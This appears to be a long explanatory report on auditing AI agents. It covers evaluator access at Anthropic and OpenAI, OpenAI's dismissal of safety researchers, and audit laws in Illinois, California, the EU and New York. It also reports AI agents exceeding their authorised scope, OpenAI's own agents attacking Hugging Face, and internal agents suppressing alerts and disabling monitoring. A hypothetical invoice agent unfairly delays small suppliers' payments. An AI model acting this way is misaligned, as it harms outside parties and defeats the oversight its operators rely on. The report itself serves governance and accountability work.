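Anthropic said the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by newer ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, a week before the company announced METR's terms.

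Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, because evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also prevent the same people from comparing two companies directly, and few people can do this work.

A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. An audit report on the council could redact suppliers' bank details without losing anything readers need. But if it redacted the number of small suppliers whose correct invoices the agent had refused, nobody could check its finding on fairness. METR's right to comment on redactions is valuable because readers can at least learn that an important number is missing.

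More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. METR has proposed private staff interviews and timely publication of assessments.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, which raised the question of whether employees will speak freely in such interviews. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the inquiry.

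According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

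OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also referred to a serious breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter, but didn't say what it was. Balesni invited the company to put its specific concerns in writing.

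The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but the three can't rebut an undisclosed breach. Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to break with METR hasn't come true so far. METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and is one of the four assessors OpenAI chose in November.

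Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders. Someone who knows about a disabled monitor may now prefer not to mention it. Apollo must also tell OpenAI when an unapproved employee wants to talk, which gives that person another reason to stay quiet. An assessor could ask for written assurances that nobody will suffer for answering questions in good faith. If few employees came forward even then, the assessor shouldn't treat their silence as evidence that there was nothing to report.

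## Who orders the audit, who reads it and who must act on it?

Suppose an auditor finds that the invoice agent delays about 60 correct invoices a month from small builders because of notes in its memory about the builders' past mistakes. The report goes to the head of finance, who assumes the IT department will deal with it. The IT department runs the software but has no say over which suppliers get priority, so it waits for instructions. Everyone who reads the report agrees with it, but no one acts on it, so the agent keeps delaying the invoices.

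### Who does what inside the organisation

The Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI*, a white paper for business leaders, asks how a director could show that an agent's decisions were reasonable, lawful and in line with what the organisation intended. A director can't do this alone. Large organisations often divide such work between the managers who run an activity, specialists who monitor its risks, and internal auditors who check both and report to the board, but an agent also needs somebody who can stop it.

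| Role | At the council | What they do with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of payments, by name | Accepts or disputes it in writing, and fixes the fault |
| Risk function | The risk manager | Judges how serious it is and whether other agents have the same fault |
| Internal audit | The chief internal auditor | Checks whether the fix worked |
| Board committee | The councillors on the audit committee | Settle disputes, and decide whether to live with a fault that the owner can't remove |
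| Stop authority | A duty officer outside the payments team | Suspends the agent, or one of its permissions, without asking anyone first |

A named person, rather than a department, should be responsible for acting on the audit's findings, because a person can be asked why nothing was done. Internal auditors shouldn't design the fix, since they would later be judging their own work.

The head of payments shouldn't be the only person with the power to stop the agent, because switching it off would mean missing the 30-day target the head answers for. Manheim and colleagues point to crewed spaceflight, where organisations gave lower-level decision-makers more power to veto when they noticed problems. The duty officer also needs a way to stop only part of the agent's work. Suspending all of it would leave staff with 8,000 extra invoices a month, and few people would dare to do that over 60 late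 ones. Sending only the small builders' invoices to staff would be much easier to justify.

### From finding to recheck

The owner should see the auditor's draft and may correct its facts, but not negotiate its conclusion. For the delayed invoices, the rest might go like this:

1. Within two days, the duty officer sends small builders' invoices to staff.
2. Within two weeks, the head of payments accepts the finding and sets a date for the fix, or explains in writing why it is wrong.
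3. The payments team deletes the notes and stops the agent from using its memory to decide which supplier comes first.
4. The team works out which builders waited too long, tells them and pays any interest it owes.
5. Internal audit checks new invoices.
6. The committee closes the finding, or asks the head of payments why it is still open.

The first step comes before anyone has agreed on a remedy because the agent keeps delaying invoices in the meantime. If the council took a month to finish the report, waited six weeks for the next committee meeting and spent another month on the fix, the agent would delay 210 more invoices, at 60 a month for three and a half months. With a two-day limit on the first step, it would delay about four.

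The recheck needs its own standard. Suppose the 60 delayed invoices were 5% of those that small builders sent. After the fix, internal audit examines 60 new ones and finds no delays. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of this would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

so the fix has probably helped. But by the rule of three, the delay rate could still be almost 5%. To show that it is below 1%, internal audit would need about 300 invoices without a delay, or roughly a week's worth from small builders.

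Some findings will stay open because the remedy costs more than the council will pay. The committee can accept these faults, but it should record who accepted each one and when the acceptance expires, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. Both the Journal and ITPro give the reason that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's internal tests. If that account is right, an internal finding stopped a major product weeks before its planned release.

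Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI is selling the model, but checking why it shelved the release is harder. They would need to know what tasks the model was given in testing, how often it exceeded its scope, what rate OpenAI would have accepted and whether the company had set that rate in advance. Without this information, they can't tell a strict safety rule from an ordinary commercial judgment, since customers wouldn't want an agent that ignores its instructions either. OpenAI's own staff may also be using the model despite the shelved public release, and METR's report in May was about such internal agents.

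The council could do better with little extra work. If it rejected a new version of its agent for paying incorrect invoices in 9 of 300 staged tests, it could publish the 3% error rate, the limit it had set and a description of the tests.

### Rules from outside

An organisation may ignore its own auditors, so governments and standards bodies have added rules. The table compares two California laws passed in September 2026 with an Illinois law, the EU's AI Act, an international standard, a White House accord and New York City's older law on hiring software.

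| Rule | Who is covered | Who audits, and against what | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models, with revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028, against the law's requirements | The public and the state, after redactions | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
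| California AB 1405 | Outside auditors who check controls needed to comply with state law, from 2029 | The state may investigate the auditors, against rules on independence and reporting | The auditee gets the audit report; the public sees the register of auditors | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that choose to take part | Verification organisations designated by the state | The state gets a yearly report from each verification organisation | Nothing for a company that stays out |
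| EU AI Act | Mainly providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself, against the Act's requirements | Authorities, on request | Correction or withdrawal of the system, and fines |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want a certificate | A certification body, against requirements for managing AI | Anyone to whom the organisation shows its certificate | No certificate |
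| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | An external auditor, covering internal controls | Nobody outside can insist on seeing it | No legal penalty |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | An independent auditor, yearly, for differences by sex and race | The public, as a summary | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |

These rules probably wouldn't require an audit of a British council's invoice agent, so councillors who wanted one would have to order it themselves.

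### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than similar laws in California and New York because it makes developers hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, their developers must also publish a *framework* that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains each deviation.

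The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. It gives the auditor a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. METR has no such legal right at Anthropic or OpenAI.

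The audit's weak point is that the developer writes the framework used as the criterion. The law specifies which subjects the framework must cover but not how much risk is too much. A developer could therefore pass by setting itself a lenient limit, just as the council could by choosing an easy definition of fairness. The audit also covers only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so an agent that treated thousands of small suppliers unfairly would be outside its scope.

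The law also doesn't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Under the engrossed text, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so an honest report could help the attorney general start a case. But the developer sends the state a redacted copy, and only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger reason to comply.

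The law's reporting deadline also gives companies with poor monitoring more time. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so even if the attack had met the law's definition, the 72 hours would have started late.

Developers must publish a transparency report when they make a new model available to others, so a decision to shelve a model, like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, wouldn't trigger one. The engrossed text does require summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but developers send these confidentially to a state agency.

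The same text requires a large developer to let safety staff report dangers anonymously and to tell them each month what it has done in response. The developer must also share these reports with its directors every quarter, leaving out any director the employee has accused.

### California regulates the auditors

The law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars unregistered people, from 2029, from selling or conducting audits of the controls an organisation needs to comply with state law. It doesn't order any company to have an audit. A firm that checked a Californian city's AI agent only against the city's own fairness policy would probably not have to register, so much ethical auditing would remain unregulated.

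Registered auditors may not evaluate systems they helped to build, which would rule out the consultancy that installed the invoice agent. They also may not negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit. An earlier draft barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can now apply as soon as the report is finished.

The most useful provision may be the one requiring the report to state what the auditor didn't assess within the agreed scope and where the evidence had material gaps. If the council's log lacked approvals, the auditor would have to say so. But the report goes to the auditee, and this law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

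The companion law, SB 813, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. Under an early draft, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified system injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to pay for certification, but a careless certifier could have made it harder for victims to win compensation. The enacted version, as its official summary describes it, has no such presumption.

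### Self-assessment, certificates and promises

Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and only some need an outside body. But a provider that learns its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. For a large company, fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the 2026 amendments, the main duties for these systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

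ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects faults. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against the first. Suppliers could learn from a certificate that the council has a procedure for dealing with findings, but not how often the invoice agent refuses correct invoices. The audit of AstraZeneca had the same limit.

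The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is not legally enforceable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying its November agreements with outside assessors support its commitments under the accord. That statement is weak evidence that the accord changed anything, because OpenAI's chief executive had already promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing.

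Some members of Congress want a firmer federal rule. A proposed bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. Under the engrossed Illinois text, a developer could follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule required independent audits at least roughly as strict.

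### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of what an audit mandate achieves, because the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

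For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this situation *null compliance*.

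An employer whose results look bad has a further reason not to publish them, since rejected applicants could use them in a discrimination case. If it does publish them, the audit law doesn't require it to fix the tool. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher and reports a ratio of 0.6. The employer meets its duty under the audit law by publishing that ratio, even if the tool is unfair.

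New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied on complaints, although applicants rarely know which software rejected them. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, most never reached the department.

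This evidence concerns a weakly enforced law on hiring software, and it doesn't show whether the audits that took place improved any tools. But it suggests what to look for in newer laws. The engrossed Illinois text avoids one of New York's problems by having the state publish a list of the large developers that have registered, which anyone could compare with the audits on the companies' websites. A developer that wrongly claimed to be below the computing threshold would still be hard to catch, because outsiders can't see how much computing power it used.

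### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also act without an audit law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair business practice laws, which apply to all kinds of companies.

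Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He describes the attack as one of at least 80 incidents. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The court hasn't yet ruled on the allegations.

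The case shows how hard it can be to get evidence, even with legal powers. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), says the company has provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If so, the researchers OpenAI invited in July and August have seen far more than the state has. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will keep doing so.

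Both sides also cite what OpenAI has published. The company's spokesman points to the independent report on the attack as evidence of its openness. The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less, which is a good argument for making certain reports compulsory, so that a company can't reduce its legal risk by staying silent.

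### The case for an audit standards board

Krywko notes that auditors have no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. One auditor might pass the invoice agent after 30 staged tests and another only after 3,000, and both could call their work an audit. California's new law tells registered auditors to follow widely recognised standards, but only to the extent that appropriate ones are available.

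Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to fill this gap. It would maintain standards for how auditors must examine AI systems, which are separate from standards for what the systems themselves must do. Independent bodies already maintain audit standards in accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Manheim and colleagues argue that standards written by industry lack credibility and that rules fixed in legislation go out of date. Internal audits can also miss what a model can be used to do. None had tested whether a model that only produced text could run multi-step projects, which seemed impossible until early 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT connected several copies of one to do so.

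A board could end up serving the industry it was meant to check. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened in the regulation of medicines, where differing national standards have also duplicated work and harmed consumers, especially in poorer countries. Developers could also train models on any standard test the board published. The board could reduce that risk by keeping the tests secret and instead specifying how auditors must build them, how many they must run and what they must report.

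California came close to creating something similar. In June 2026, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, announced plans for a commission of industry experts, academics and officials that would write voluntary safety standards. Legislators removed the commission from SB 813 before passing the bill, and the enacted law instead has a state agency convene working groups. These groups may produce good advice, but a permanent board could revise its standards whenever agents changed.

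### Do audits provide cover for business as usual?

Manheim and colleagues warn that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", the appearance of safety without the substance. This can happen even if every sentence in the audit is true. The council could commission an audit of whether its agent pays within 30 days, publish the 98% result and never ask about small suppliers. If a builder then complained of unfair treatment, a spokesman could reply that independent experts had examined the agent.

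Outside auditors can also come to sympathise with the people they examine. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing evaluators among a company's staff is likely to lead to "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, made a similar point about auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks. But he also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building would limit the access they need most.

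Defenders of audits can point to findings that companies wouldn't have chosen to publicise, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May and the outside investigators' account of the Hugging Face attack. A company that avoided audits could offer only its own assurances, and outsiders would have less to challenge them with. Even a narrow audit has a stated scope, so critics can point out what it omitted.

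These replies work only for audits whose findings the auditor can publish, not for a private report that stays with the head of finance. They also don't show that bad news leads to a remedy. The council could address both problems by announcing, before the auditor starts, what it will do if the agent fails. For example, it could promise that if the wrongful refusal rates for small and large suppliers differ by more than one percentage point, staff will take over all refusals until the agent passes a recheck. Suppliers could then hold the council to that promise without proving the unfairness themselves.
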